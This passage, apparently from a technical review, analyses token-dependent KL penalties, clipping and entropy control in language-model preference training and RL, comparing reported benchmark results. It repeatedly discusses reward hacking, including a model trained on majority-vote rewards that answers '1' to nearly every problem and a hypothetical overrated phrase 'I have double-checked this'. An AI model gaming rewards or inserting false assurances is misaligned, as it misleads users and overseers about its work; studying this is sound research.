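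The highest weights went mostly to judgement words such as "Yes", "No", "True" and "False", and, in one of the two models, to negations such as "doesn".

Huang and colleagues say that the weight makes the KL penalty strictest on important tokens, which they acknowledge may seem backwards. They argue that important tokens dominate the implicit reward and are therefore "highly susceptible to reward hacking and over-optimization", so the incentive to change them needs a matching penalty.

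To get rid of the normalizers, they treat the weighted sum of log-probabilities as if it were the log-probability of a response. That leaves one normalizer per prompt, which cancels. The step is approximate because the weights depend on both complete responses, and they prove a bound on the result's distance from the true optimum. The bound grows with the largest weight. In one of their datasets, the top token of a preferred response received on average 9% of the attention in a response of about 357 tokens, roughly 33 times the average weight. With a weight that large, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, unless training changes each token's probability by less than about 0.002%, so it is uninformative in practice.

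They trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on about 60,000 preference pairs each and compared the method with twelve others. Three benchmarks recur in this literature, all judged by a language model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often the judge prefers a model's answer to that of an older GPT-4 model, and on MT-Bench the judge scores answers out of 10. On the instruction-tuned Llama, attention weights raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from DPO's 49.0% to 60.8% but lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 54.0% to 52.1%. On the other Llama, they slightly lowered the length-controlled rate on AlpacaEval and raised the Arena-Hard rate from 38.5% to 49.7%. Token-level DPO did much worse than DPO on both models, though its settings had not been tuned as carefully as DPO's.

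The gains don't depend closely on the exact weights. Two ways of setting them both scored well above DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Combining attention from all layers gave 54.8%. Asking the model to divide each response into parts and rate their importance from 1 to 5 gave 58.0%, with a sixth of the training pairs but five passes over them.

### Credit that changes during training

Se-DPO derives its weights from the model being trained. For each token, a small network takes the size of the implicit reward, |r̂_t|, and the reference model's entropy at that position, and outputs a credit. Zhao and colleagues then scale the credits so that they average 1 within each response. Every credit is 1 for the first 4% of training.

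The choice of these two inputs assumes that each token's implicit reward is a noisy estimate of its true reward. Minimizing the noise in the total for a fixed amount of signal then requires giving each token credit in proportion to the size of its true reward divided by the variance of its noise. The implicit reward is used to approximate the size of the true reward, and entropy to approximate the variance. Entropy tracks the noise fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between a token's entropy and how much its implicit reward varied across later checkpoints.

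Which tokens matter most also changes during training. In an ordinary DPO run, there was only 56% overlap between the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early on and those at the end. Meng and colleagues found a similar shift in reinforcement learning. Freezing the credits at the end of the warm-up added less than a percentage point to DPO's AlpacaEval win rate in every setting. But the implicit rewards are still small and noisy at that stage, so this result is weak evidence of how well a good fixed set of weights would do.

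Zhao and colleagues trained three models on about 60,000 pairs per setting and compared their method with DPO, *TGDPO* and SimPO, another preference loss. The table shows their results beside those of Huang and colleagues for the same instruction-tuned Llama, with the same reward model labelling the pairs. The AlpacaEval figures are raw win rates. The two groups' numbers are not comparable, because the Llama model's scores differed greatly between them even before preference training.

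| Reported by | Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Before training | 32.6% | 37.6% | 6.8 |
| | DPO | 44.7% | 54.0% | 6.7 |
| | Attention weights | 58.3% | 52.1% | 7.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Before training | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| | DPO | 41.7% | 30.4% | 8.0 |
| | Se-DPO | 47.2% | 42.6% | 7.4 |

Se-DPO won more comparisons than DPO on both head-to-head benchmarks, but its MT-Bench score fell below that of the untrained model. The contrast was sharper when a different reward model labelled the pairs. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6% with Se-DPO, while the MT-Bench score dropped from 8.2 to 6.9. Se-DPO's AlpacaEval answers were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but it still led by 9 points after the correction for length.

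In the run shown in the table, Se-DPO scored above 9 on writing and role-play and below 5 on reasoning, coding and mathematics. Zhao and colleagues leave this trade-off for later work. Over-optimization could look like a model giving longer answers that please a judge while getting lower marks than it did before training. It is impossible to say whether that happened here without the same breakdown for the untrained model or measurements taken during training.

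### Opposite explanations, the same form of loss

Huang's group argues for keeping important tokens closer to the reference model, while Zhao's group argues for letting them move further from it. Yet both losses multiply an important token's log-ratio by a larger weight.

Se-DPO's loss does not match its derivation. The derivation gives each token a reward of r̂_t/c_t plus the normalizer, but the loss uses c_t × r̂_t. With β = 0.1, a credit c_t of 2 and a log-ratio of 1, the log-ratio contributes 0.05 to the reward in the derivation but 0.2 in the loss. In the exact token-weighted version of DPO, a weight of 0.2 corresponds to β_t = 0.2, which doubles the ordinary penalty, whereas Se-DPO is meant to halve it. As written, the two methods have the same weighting rule and differ in how they decide which tokens are important.

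A larger weight may not keep a token closer to the reference. Suppose a preferred response has two tokens with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, β is 0.1, and training has to raise the weighted total by 0.2. If each token should contribute half of that, their log-ratios should be 0.67 and 2.0, and the heavier token changes less, as Huang's group intends. But gradient descent pushes each token's log-ratio in proportion to its weight. If the tokens can move independently, it reaches the same total with log-ratios of 1.2 and 0.4, and the heavier token changes three times as much.

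The loss on this pair is identical in both cases. Enough varied comparisons could determine each token's share, but both methods made a single pass over their pairs in the main experiments, so the shares probably depend a good deal on gradient descent. Huang and colleagues conclude from their gradient analysis that the model learns more on heavily weighted tokens, which seems to conflict with the claim that the same weights restrain those tokens. Comparing per-token KL at heavily and lightly weighted tokens after training would show which effect is stronger.

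Neither paper directly tests how its method affects reward hacking. The claim that attention weights guard against it rests on an argument, and the reported results are only final win rates and scores. The Se-DPO paper makes no such claim, and the method's design could make exploitation worse. If annotators overrate "I have double-checked this", training raises the implicit reward at "I", which can give that token more credit and so raise its reward even faster. Zhao and colleagues checked that high-credit tokens were not especially noisy late in training, but a consistent error in the labels would pass that check because it isn't noise.

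The results can't separate the effects of weighting the reward and weighting the penalty, because changing the weight on a log-ratio changes both. Only SparsePO gives them separate masks. Separate masks reached slightly higher rewards on film reviews, but shared masks did better on the reasoning and instruction tests, at 6.65 against 6.25. The learned masks also come from minimizing the preference loss, so a token can get a large KL mask because that helps fit the labels, whether or not the policy needs restraining at that token.

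Uneven weights can also act like a higher learning rate. If tokens move independently, the weighted total at first grows in proportion to the average squared weight, which is 1 for uniform weights and about 21 for the attention weights on the instruction-tuned Llama's preferred responses. The real difference is smaller because the optimizer rescales its updates. It could still account for some of the gain, especially since three very different weightings all beat DPO on AlpacaEval. Shuffling the same weights among the tokens of each response would keep this effect and remove any benefit from their placement.

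Online training allows a cleaner experiment, because the reward there comes from outside the model and β_t can vary while the reward stays fixed.

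## Reinforcement learning with token-dependent KL penalties, clipping and entropy control

Most researchers who have varied the constraint from token to token in online training wanted to prevent entropy collapse rather than reduce reward exploitation. In entropy collapse, a model becomes nearly certain of every token early in training, writes much the same solution each time and stops finding better ones. These researchers worked almost entirely on problems with checkable answers, where the proxy reward nearly matches true quality.

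### Loosening the penalty where the reference model is unsure

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, chose a task in which it is easy to see which tokens have to change. They trained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add longer numbers. The reward was 1 for the right sum and 0 otherwise. The model could already do most of the steps, but at a few positions it had to deal with an extra digit and tended to treat the number as if it were shorter. A mistake there always led to a wrong sum. The researchers call the tokens at these positions critical tokens.

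The model was also less certain at these positions. The researchers measure certainty as

J(h_t) = (H_max − H(h_t)) / H_max

where H is the reference model's token entropy and H_max is the highest value it could take. J is 1 when the next token is certain and 0 when all tokens are equally likely. At critical tokens J was lower than elsewhere by 0.33 for models trained on up to three digits and by 0.13 for those trained on up to seven. The prioritized KL penalty uses this difference to set the coefficient:

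β_t = β · J(h_t)^k

With k = 10, for example, a token with a certainty of 0.99 keeps 90% of the penalty, and one with a certainty of 0.6 keeps 0.6%. The weight depends only on the text so far, so the earlier derivation of the optimal policy still applies.

Vassoyan and colleagues took a model trained on up to seven digits and taught it to handle eight. It learned considerably better with the prioritized penalty than with the standard one, over a wide range of k. They also tracked the probability of the right choice at two critical tokens. This probability rose and stayed high under the prioritized penalty, but often fell back to its starting value under the standard one.

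J never exceeds 1, so the prioritized penalty is also smaller in total than a standard penalty with the same β. A uniform penalty with a lower coefficient might also have let the critical tokens change. The method depends on the reference model having low confidence where it is wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not address overconfidence. In this task, the model was uncertain where it made errors because the new digit took it outside its training data.

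### Dual-token constraints

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, apply a similar idea to larger models, and vary clipping as well as the KL penalty. Their method, Archer, ranks the tokens in each response by entropy. It treats the top fifth as reasoning tokens, with a clipping limit of 0.5 and no KL penalty. The rest count as knowledge tokens, with a clipping limit of 0.2 and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The objective for one token is

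min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε_t, 1 + ε_t) A_t ) − β_t KL_t

The researchers rank tokens within each response because overall entropy varies widely between responses. A single threshold for the whole batch would have labelled as few as 4.34% of the tokens in some low-entropy responses as reasoning tokens. However, ranking this way makes a token's weight depend on later text, so the formula for the optimal policy is no longer exact.

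The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Top fifth only" is the method of Wang, Yu and colleagues, which trains only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy.

| Base model | Before training | GRPO | Top fifth only | Archer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.8% | 53.5% | – | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 61.6% | 65.0% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 67.9% |
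| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53.3% | 68.8% | – | 74.6% |

These are large gains over GRPO, but the GRPO runs had no KL penalty and a clipping range of 0.2 down and 0.28 up, so several things changed at once. The ablations are more informative. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the smallest model scored 29.4% with the full method and 27.7% with a clipping limit of 0.2 for every token, which is a fairly direct comparison of token-dependent and uniform clipping. But with a limit of 0.6 on the reasoning tokens it scored only 26.0%, below the uniform setting, so either the method needs careful tuning or the scores are noisy.

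Removing the KL penalty from the knowledge tokens lowered the score to 26.6%, and raising it fivefold lowered it to 26.2%. Without the penalty, entropy fell quickly and the model repeated itself more. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that a uniform KL penalty slowed learning and reduced final performance, but their table of KL weights omits the uniform penalty, which is the most relevant comparison for token-dependent penalties.

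That a coefficient of 0.001 has any effect is also surprising. At the optimum, a difference in value of 0.01 would multiply a token's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The penalty presumably helps by slowing the model's drift during a run that stops long before the optimum, rather than by changing which policy is best.

### TEPO's penalty on rewarded tokens

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Policy Optimization*, penalize a token only if it has a positive advantage and the entropy at its position is falling. These are tokens from successful responses where the model is becoming more certain. The penalty in their method, TEPO, is

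β · M_t · KL( π ‖ π_old ), with M_t = 1 if A_t > 0 and ΔH_t < 0, and M_t = 0 otherwise

Here π_old is the model that generated the current batch, not a fixed reference model, so the penalty resets to zero with each new batch. Like clipping, it slows the model's change but doesn't keep it close to where it started training.

The researchers tested several choices of token on Qwen2.5-7B, using seven mathematics benchmarks. The table gives both their published average and the simple mean of the seven scores, because the two differ.

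| Tokens with the penalty | Published average | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 34.6% |
| All | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Positive advantage, entropy falling (TEPO) | 32.6% | 35.0% |
| Negative advantage, entropy rising | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| Either of these two groups | 32.0% | 34.2% |

The uniform row uses β = 0.001, the same value as TEPO. TEPO comes first on both averages, but its lead over no penalty is 0.4 points, smaller than the 0.55-point gap at the same stage of training between two runs of ordinary GRPO that differed only in their random seed. The two TEPO runs were much closer together, at 32.62% and 32.59%. Compared with no penalty, the uniform penalty raised one average and lowered the other.

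Larger uniform penalties hurt performance. With β = 0.1 the published average fell to 26.3%, and with β = 1 the model had stopped solving any problems within 24 steps. Yet Lin and colleagues used β = 1 for TEPO on Qwen3-14B, where it reached 44.0% against 41.5% for GRPO. Limiting a penalty to selected tokens may therefore let developers use a larger coefficient without hurting performance, though the difference in models could also explain the result. Lin and colleagues say they have not worked out why the constraint helps.

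### What clipping does to one token

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, write out the effect of clipping on the logits. Suppose the model wrote token a, with advantage A and probability ratio ρ. The pushes on the logits are approximately

- ρ (1 − π(a)) A for the token the model wrote
- −ρ π(v) A for every other token v in the vocabulary.

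Once a token with a positive advantage reaches its clipping limit, its gradient becomes zero, so the update no longer pushes that token's probability up or its alternatives' probabilities down.

Unlike a KL penalty, clipping doesn't pull a token's probability back once its ratio has passed the limit. Updates for other tokens can push it further, since they change the same weights. Clipping also has no effect on the first update from each batch, because the model hasn't changed since it generated the responses and every ratio is 1. If a developer makes only one update per batch, the limit therefore has no effect at any value.

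### A higher upper limit

The upper clipping limit mostly affects low-probability tokens. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to write shorter answers and examined which tokens reached the limit. Clipping affected only about 1% of tokens. Many of these were words that a model uses to change course, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which had low probabilities and appeared where entropy was high.

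Raising only the upper limit lets such words keep gaining probability when they lead to a correct answer. With this change, entropy in Liu, Dong and colleagues' training run fell at first, then rose again instead of vanishing. They note that these words also tend to make responses longer, which matters if the reward favours length.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B under several different limits, with four updates per batch and no KL penalty. They tested each resulting model 64 times on every problem in five mathematics benchmarks.

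| Limit down / up | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 0.2 / 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| 0.28 / 0.2 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| 0.12 / 0.2 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

The higher upper limit raised entropy thirtyfold, and the model solved a few more problems at least once, but its average accuracy dropped by a point. Loosening the lower limit has the opposite effect on entropy, because that limit applies to tokens with negative advantages and loosening it lets training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens closer to zero. Removing clipping completely did no harm in this set-up, but there were only four updates per batch, and the result may not hold with more.

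Increasing the number of updates per batch from one to four raised the reward on the training problems, but average test accuracy rose by less than a point and the share of problems solved at least once fell from 74.4% to 71.3%. Jin and colleagues suggest overfitting. Reward exploitation can also raise training reward while test scores stay flat, but overfitting is more likely here because the reward was an answer check.

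### Limiting the whole response

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) limits the change in a whole response. For a response of T tokens it computes

w = ( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/T) = exp( (1/T) Σ_t log ρ_t )

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If w passes the limit, clipping removes the update for every token in the response.

One argument for this is that the reward belongs to the whole response, so the correction for using slightly old data should too. Lin and colleagues add that a single token's ratio ignores how changes earlier in the text affect which contexts the model reaches. In practice, token-level ratios can also jump in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, because a small update can send a token through different parts. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) credits GSPO with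 stopping the collapses that token-level ratios cause in these models.

In Lin and colleagues' comparison, GSPO improved modestly on GRPO on ordinary models, scoring 31.3% against 30.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and 42.3% against 41.5% on Qwen3-14B. TEPO uses the same w but gives every token in the batch equal weight, whereas GSPO averages within each response first. Without a KL penalty, TEPO reached 32.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. So about four-fifths of TEPO's gain over GRPO on that model (1.36 of 1.74 points) came from the parts that treat all tokens in a response alike.

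A limit on w and a limit on each token's ratio restrain different changes. Training could raise the probability of "I", at the start of "I have double-checked this", from 2% to 90% in a 1,000-token response and change nothing else. That token's ratio would be 45, far above any ordinary clipping limit, but w would rise by only 0.4%. If every token instead became 1% more likely, w would rise by 1%, though no token would come near its own limit. A limit on w therefore restrains small changes spread through a response more than a large change at one token. If exploitation is concentrated in a few tokens, GSPO constrains it less than per-token clipping does, and the constraint loosens further as responses get longer.

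### Why covariance lowers entropy

Entropy control starts from a short calculation. At one position, let the model give token a the probability π(a), and let an update change its logit by a small amount Δz_a. The softmax turns this into a change in probability of

Δπ(a) = π(a) ( Δz_a − Σ_b π(b) Δz_b )

The probabilities still have to add up to one, so these changes sum to zero. Entropy is −Σ π log π, and to first order its change is −Σ Δπ(a) log π(a). Putting the two together gives

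ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π(a), Δz_a )

where the covariance is over next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Entropy falls when the update raises the logits of tokens that are already likely.

It remains to say what the update is. An ordinary policy-gradient step with learning rate η changes each logit by η π(a)(A(a) − Ā), where Ā is the average advantage. A natural-gradient step, which allows for how strongly each logit affects the probabilities, changes it by η A(a). In that case

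ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log π(a), A(a) )

For two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% and advantages of +0.25 and −1, an update with η = 0.1 lowers entropy from 0.500 to 0.473 nats. Reversing the signs of the advantages makes the less likely token the better one, and entropy rises to 0.528 nats instead. Most successful responses consist of tokens to which the model already assigned high probability, so the covariance is usually positive during training and entropy drifts down.

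Jin and colleagues checked this against real training runs and found only weak correlations between the covariance and the step-to-step change in entropy. They suspect the optimizer is the reason, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but developers train language models with AdamW, which rescales the update for each parameter.

A simpler prediction matched the results better. Since the model mostly samples likely tokens, rewarding those tokens should lower entropy and penalizing them should raise it. When the researchers trained only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, entropy ended at 0.015. With only negative or zero advantages, it ended at 0.884.

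### Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and SENT

To act on individual tokens, these methods need a score for each one. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, give it as

C_t = ( log π(y_t | h_t) − m ) · ( A_t − Ā )

where m and Ā are now averages over all the tokens in the batch. Clip-Cov sets the gradient to zero for a few tokens with high scores. KL-Cov leaves the gradient in place and adds a KL penalty to high-scoring tokens. Both affect very little of the text: Lin and colleagues ran them with fractions of 0.02% and 0.2%.

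C_t compares tokens that the model wrote at different positions, whereas the covariance in the derivation compares the possible next tokens at one position. This difference changes which tokens score highest. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model had an average entropy of about 0.37 nats, so m would be about −0.37. If Ā is zero, a nearly certain token in a response with an advantage of +1 scores 0.37, and no token in that response can score higher. A token with a probability of 0.1% in a response with an advantage of −1 scores 6.5.

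So a method that ranks tokens by C_t alone will mostly select rare tokens in unsuccessful responses. Excluding these tokens from the update stops training from making them even rarer, much as a tighter lower clipping limit does. Confident tokens in successful responses also reduce entropy, but their effect comes from how many of them there are, and few will rank near the top.

Cao and colleagues' method, SENT, combines the score with token entropy to set three levels of KL penalty:

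- 0 for the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy
- 0.5 for most of the others
- 2 for those among the others with very high covariance scores.

It also samples several answers to each training problem, measures how much the final answers disagree, and orders the problems so that training starts with those where the answers agree most.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SENT averaged 44.0% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.9% for Clip-Cov, 40.6% for KL-Cov and 43.0% for training on high-entropy tokens alone. Ordinary GRPO averaged 34.9%, below the 37.8% the model scored before training. This 2.9-point decline accounts for about a third of SENT's 9.1-point lead over GRPO.

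The ablation tests the ordering and the penalties separately. With 16 attempts per problem, the averages over the six benchmarks were 35.4% for GRPO, 42.1% with only the new ordering, 42.3% with only a penalty on low-entropy tokens, 43.3% with the stronger penalty on high-covariance tokens as well, and 43.8% with everything. Reordering the problems, which doesn't distinguish between tokens, gained 6.7 of the 8.4 points by itself. The ablation has no run with a coefficient of 0.5 on every token, so it can't show how much the choice of tokens contributed.

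The covariance methods did less well in Lin and colleagues' experiments, where Clip-Cov beat GRPO by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-7B but trailed it by 0.2 points on Qwen3-14B.

### Choosing tokens at random

As a control, Jin and colleagues set gradients to zero for randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages, using the same share of tokens as in Clip-Cov. Most papers in this literature lack this kind of control.

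| Method | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 44.99% | 71.26% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 44.96% | 75.83% |
| Random tokens with positive advantages | 0.058 | 44.88% | 73.13% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.54% | 74.43% |
| One adjustable weight for all positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.66% | 73.19% |

Random selection matched Clip-Cov on average accuracy, but neither beat plain GRPO, so there was no accuracy gain to attribute to targeting. Clip-Cov did keep entropy much higher, as intended. It also led by 2.7 points in the share of problems solved at least once. Three problems from the two AIME competitions account for 2.0 of those points, because each AIME has only 30 problems and counts for a fifth of the average.

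The last row is the researchers' own proposal. It multiplies the loss for every token with a positive advantage by the same weight, which falls by 0.05 whenever entropy is below 0.2 and rises by 0.05 otherwise. It had the best average accuracy of the methods they tested, and kept entropy close to Clip-Cov's level without picking out particular tokens.

The control isn't a perfect match for Clip-Cov. Its random tokens all have positive advantages, whereas the covariance score tends to select rare tokens with negative advantages, so the two methods remove updates in different directions as well as choosing tokens differently. A closer test would draw random tokens with the same advantage sign and a similar probability. The result also comes from deleting gradients, not from applying KL penalties. The main ablations for Archer, TEPO and SENT don't include a version that applies the same penalties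 to randomly chosen tokens. Without this comparison, their gains are weak evidence that the choice of tokens matters.

### How these rules would treat an overrated phrase

Entropy, advantage and covariance depend on the model's probabilities and the reward, and they contain no information about whether the reward is right. How a method would treat "I have double-checked this" therefore depends on what else the model might have written.

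Suppose that before training, the model writes "I" at this point 2% of the time and "Answer" the other 98%. Entropy is only 0.10 nats, so the prioritized penalty, Archer and SENT would all treat this as a position to constrain tightly. The effect depends on the coefficient. If the phrase adds 0.8 to the normalized reward, SENT's coefficient of 0.5 would let its probability rise only to about 9% at the optimum, while Archer's coefficient of 0.001 would barely limit the rise. But SENT would limit a useful correction just as strongly. A minus sign that starts at 1% and raises the normalized reward by 1 would reach only 7%.

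TEPO would not penalize the phrase at first, because entropy rises until "I" has a probability of 50%. By then the exploit appears in half of all responses.

If twenty other sentences were equally likely at the same point, entropy would be about 3 nats, and the three entropy-based methods would loosen their constraints where the exploit begins. They would tighten them again inside the phrase, where the two models already assign similar probabilities and there is little KL to penalize. TEPO's penalty would start much sooner in this case, once the probability of "I" passed about 5%.

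The covariance methods would miss the phrase in both cases while it was spreading, because a rare token in a successful response has a strongly negative C_t. With the same average log-probability as before, C_t turns positive only after the token's probability passes about 69%. Clipping would slow the phrase only briefly. If its probability rose as much as clipping allows in each batch, it would go from 2% to 90% in about 21 batches with an upper limit of 0.2, and in about 10 with the limit of 0.5 that Archer gives to high-entropy tokens. A higher limit protects rare, rewarded tokens such as "Wait" from clipping, and these often include new exploits.

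Keeping entropy high is therefore not evidence of less reward hacking. A model can write varied solutions and still end each one with the same false assurance. Low entropy and reward hacking can also occur together. Tiwari and colleagues' model, for example, answered every prompt with the same empty sentence, and an entropy floor might only have made it write different empty sentences. Testing whether these methods reduce reward hacking requires a flawed reward and a separate measure of true quality.

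| Method | Selection signal | Tokens held tighter | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized KL penalty | Reference model's entropy | Those where the reference model is certain | Accuracy on longer additions |
| Archer | Entropy rank within the response | The four-fifths with the lowest entropy | Mathematics and coding accuracy, repetition |
| TEPO | Advantage and change in entropy | Positive advantage, entropy falling | Mathematics accuracy |
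| Higher upper clipping limit | Sign of the advantage | Those losing probability | Entropy, mathematics accuracy |
| GSPO | Average change over the response | All tokens in a response that changed a lot overall | Mathematics accuracy, training stability |
| Clip-Cov and KL-Cov | Covariance score | A small share with high scores | Entropy, mathematics accuracy |
| SENT | Entropy and covariance score | Low entropy, and most of all those with high scores | Entropy, mathematics and coding accuracy |
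| Random control | Chance, among positive advantages | The same share as in Clip-Cov | Entropy, mathematics and coding accuracy |

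## Training experiments that measure true quality alongside the reward

Measuring the proxy reward and true quality throughout the same training run shows whether a constraint prevents or delays the point at which quality starts to fall while the reward keeps rising. Final benchmark scores cannot show this. Few researchers have used this method to test constraints that vary by token. The most complete test used an unusually simple reward that depended almost entirely on the final answer.

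### Rewarding agreement

Ye and colleagues trained models on 7,500 math problems, using the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem. Under majority voting, a solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer among the eight, and another 1 if the answer was in the required format.

The vote is a reasonable guide at first, because when a model can often solve a problem, its sampled solutions tend to agree on the right answer. Accuracy rose early in training, then fell sharply. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average reward climbed from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2, while accuracy on the sampled solutions dropped from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to almost every problem, which is correct for about 2.4% of them.

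In one example, the model had to add the positions of a graph's two vertical asymptotes. It found both positions, added them correctly to get −5/3, and then gave its final answer as 1. Replacing the "1" with −5/3 would correct the response. This is a clear case of localized exploitation because changing one short span raised the reward and made the answer wrong.

Ye and colleagues also tracked KL separately for the answer and the reasoning. Under majority voting, KL rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens, yet overall KL was low when the model collapsed. Averaging over a whole response can hide a large change in one token. For example, if the base model would have written "1" after its working only once in 1,000 times, making that answer certain adds 6.9 nats, but only 0.014 nats per token when averaged over a 500-token response. Another run, which rewarded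 the model for its own confidence, collapsed into repetition with a spike in KL. A developer who monitored only overall KL would have noticed that collapse but missed the one caused by voting.

The uniform penalty in these runs was too weak to matter. With β = 0.005, the 6.9 nats in this example reduce the reward by about 0.035, while winning the vote can add as much as 1. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a stronger uniform penalty would have failed.

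It also doesn't show that exploitation generally concentrates in final answers. When the reward comes from a vote on final answers, changing the answer is the most direct way to gain reward, as Lemma 4 assumes. But a learned preference model's score can depend on wording anywhere in a response. When Ye and colleagues rewarded the reasoning instead, using three process reward models, accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2% within roughly 40 training steps. They don't describe what the trained models wrote, so it isn't clear where in the responses the exploitation took place.

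### Blocking the reward on the answer

Ye and colleagues' remedy, outcome-masked GRPO (OM-GRPO), still calculates rewards from the final answers but blocks the reward's gradient on the answer tokens. The model's answers can then change only if its reasoning changes or if training on other tokens alters the weights that all positions share. The main formula keeps the KL penalty on the answer tokens, while the version used in the proofs drops it, and neither version increases it.

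With the mask, accuracy stayed close to that of a model rewarded for correct answers, even over ten passes through the training problems. Without it, accuracy collapsed again. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, held up better under voting, but its accuracy still fell to 75.1% after rising from 76.3% to 79.8%. With OM-GRPO, its accuracy went from 76.4% to 80.3%.

The researchers also tested partial masks, which let answer tokens receive a fraction of the gradient from the vote:

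| Weight of the vote on answer tokens | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| 0 | Stable |
| 0.25 | Stable, close to the full mask |
| 0.50 | Gradual decline |
| 0.75 | Rapid collapse |

This is better causal evidence than a comparison with and without the mask, because the damage increases with the weight on one span while the rest of the method stays the same. It doesn't show that a weight of 0.25 is safe in the long run, since a smaller weight might only delay the collapse.

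The weights apply to the reward, not the KL penalty. If the penalty stays in place, cutting the reward on a token to a quarter shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as quadrupling β on that token. But in the example above, a β of 0.02 would reduce the reward by only 0.14. So the run with a weight of 0.25 was probably stable because the answer tokens changed more slowly, not because the penalty had begun to outweigh the vote.

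OM-GRPO changes the reward in two other ways. It uses a soft vote, in which each solution's reward is the share of answers that match its own, instead of an all-or-nothing reward. It also shows the model two of its own solutions at a time and asks for a final answer, which adds 56 votes that take little compute to the original eight. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general knowledge.

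| Training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority voting | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| OM-GRPO without the mask | 34.2 | 30.7 | 42.2 |
| OM-GRPO without the paired comparisons | 34.3 | 30.9 | 42.4 |
| OM-GRPO without the soft vote | 34.6 | 31.0 | 42.8 |
| OM-GRPO | 35.2 | 31.2 | 43.3 |
| Correct answers as the reward | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

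Removing the mask lowers the average by only 0.5 to 1.1 points, despite the collapse to almost zero, because Ye and colleagues scored the baselines that collapsed late at their best checkpoint, which they chose using validation accuracy. The averages therefore largely leave out the collapse, which is visible in the curves of reward and accuracy during training. A developer with no correct answers could not choose a checkpoint this way, so the mask helps more in practice than the averages suggest.

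Ye and colleagues found a similar collapse on a writing task, where they rewarded the model for being certain about the text in its answer section. Without the mask, the model soon wrote only three dots in that section for nearly every prompt. With the mask, its score fell at first but recovered and ended at 4.04, compared with 3.52 for the last unmasked checkpoint before the collapse. The masked span contained the whole piece of writing, so the method does not depend on the answer being short.

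### Whether the collapse moved into the reasoning

A masked model could still win the vote by ending its reasoning with "so the answer must be 1". Ye and colleagues report one direct check for this, in a single sentence. They state that "reasoning-process consistency" among solutions to the same problem stayed at zero throughout training, and conclude that the collapse did not move into the reasoning.

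They don't define this measure. If it counts solutions with identical working, it would be zero for almost any model, because eight solutions of several hundred tokens each will hardly ever match word for word. It would be zero even if all eight ended with the same unsupported sentence after different reasoning. The check can therefore rule out a model that recites one fixed text, but probably not one that adds the same bad sentence to every solution.

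Accuracy is better evidence, because it should have dropped if a false consensus had spread widely through the reasoning. With OM-GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved from 53.0% to 64.4% on the validation problems and finished at 63.7%. On the nine benchmarks, the masked models also came within 0.7 points of models trained on correct answers. These results don't rule out a small shift, or one that would appear only with longer training.

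The researchers also had the reasoning rated on AIME 2025 problems. OM-GRPO scored 89.3% for correctness and majority voting 77.8%. For whether the reasoning supported the answer, the scores were 80% and 50%. This second difference fits the asymptote example, in which the working didn't match the answer. But the OM-GRPO model answered only 2.5% of these problems correctly, and the voting model 2.1%, so the 89.3% rating can't mean that the solutions worked. It may reflect the share of steps that looked valid.

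### Penalizing tokens that the reward model has rarely seen

With a learned reward model, nobody knows in advance which span to mask. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead select tokens by how unusual they would be in the reward model's training data. They train the reward model on the same preference data both to score responses and to predict the next token. A token is *supported* if the model predicts it with a probability above a small threshold, 0.0001 in the main experiments.

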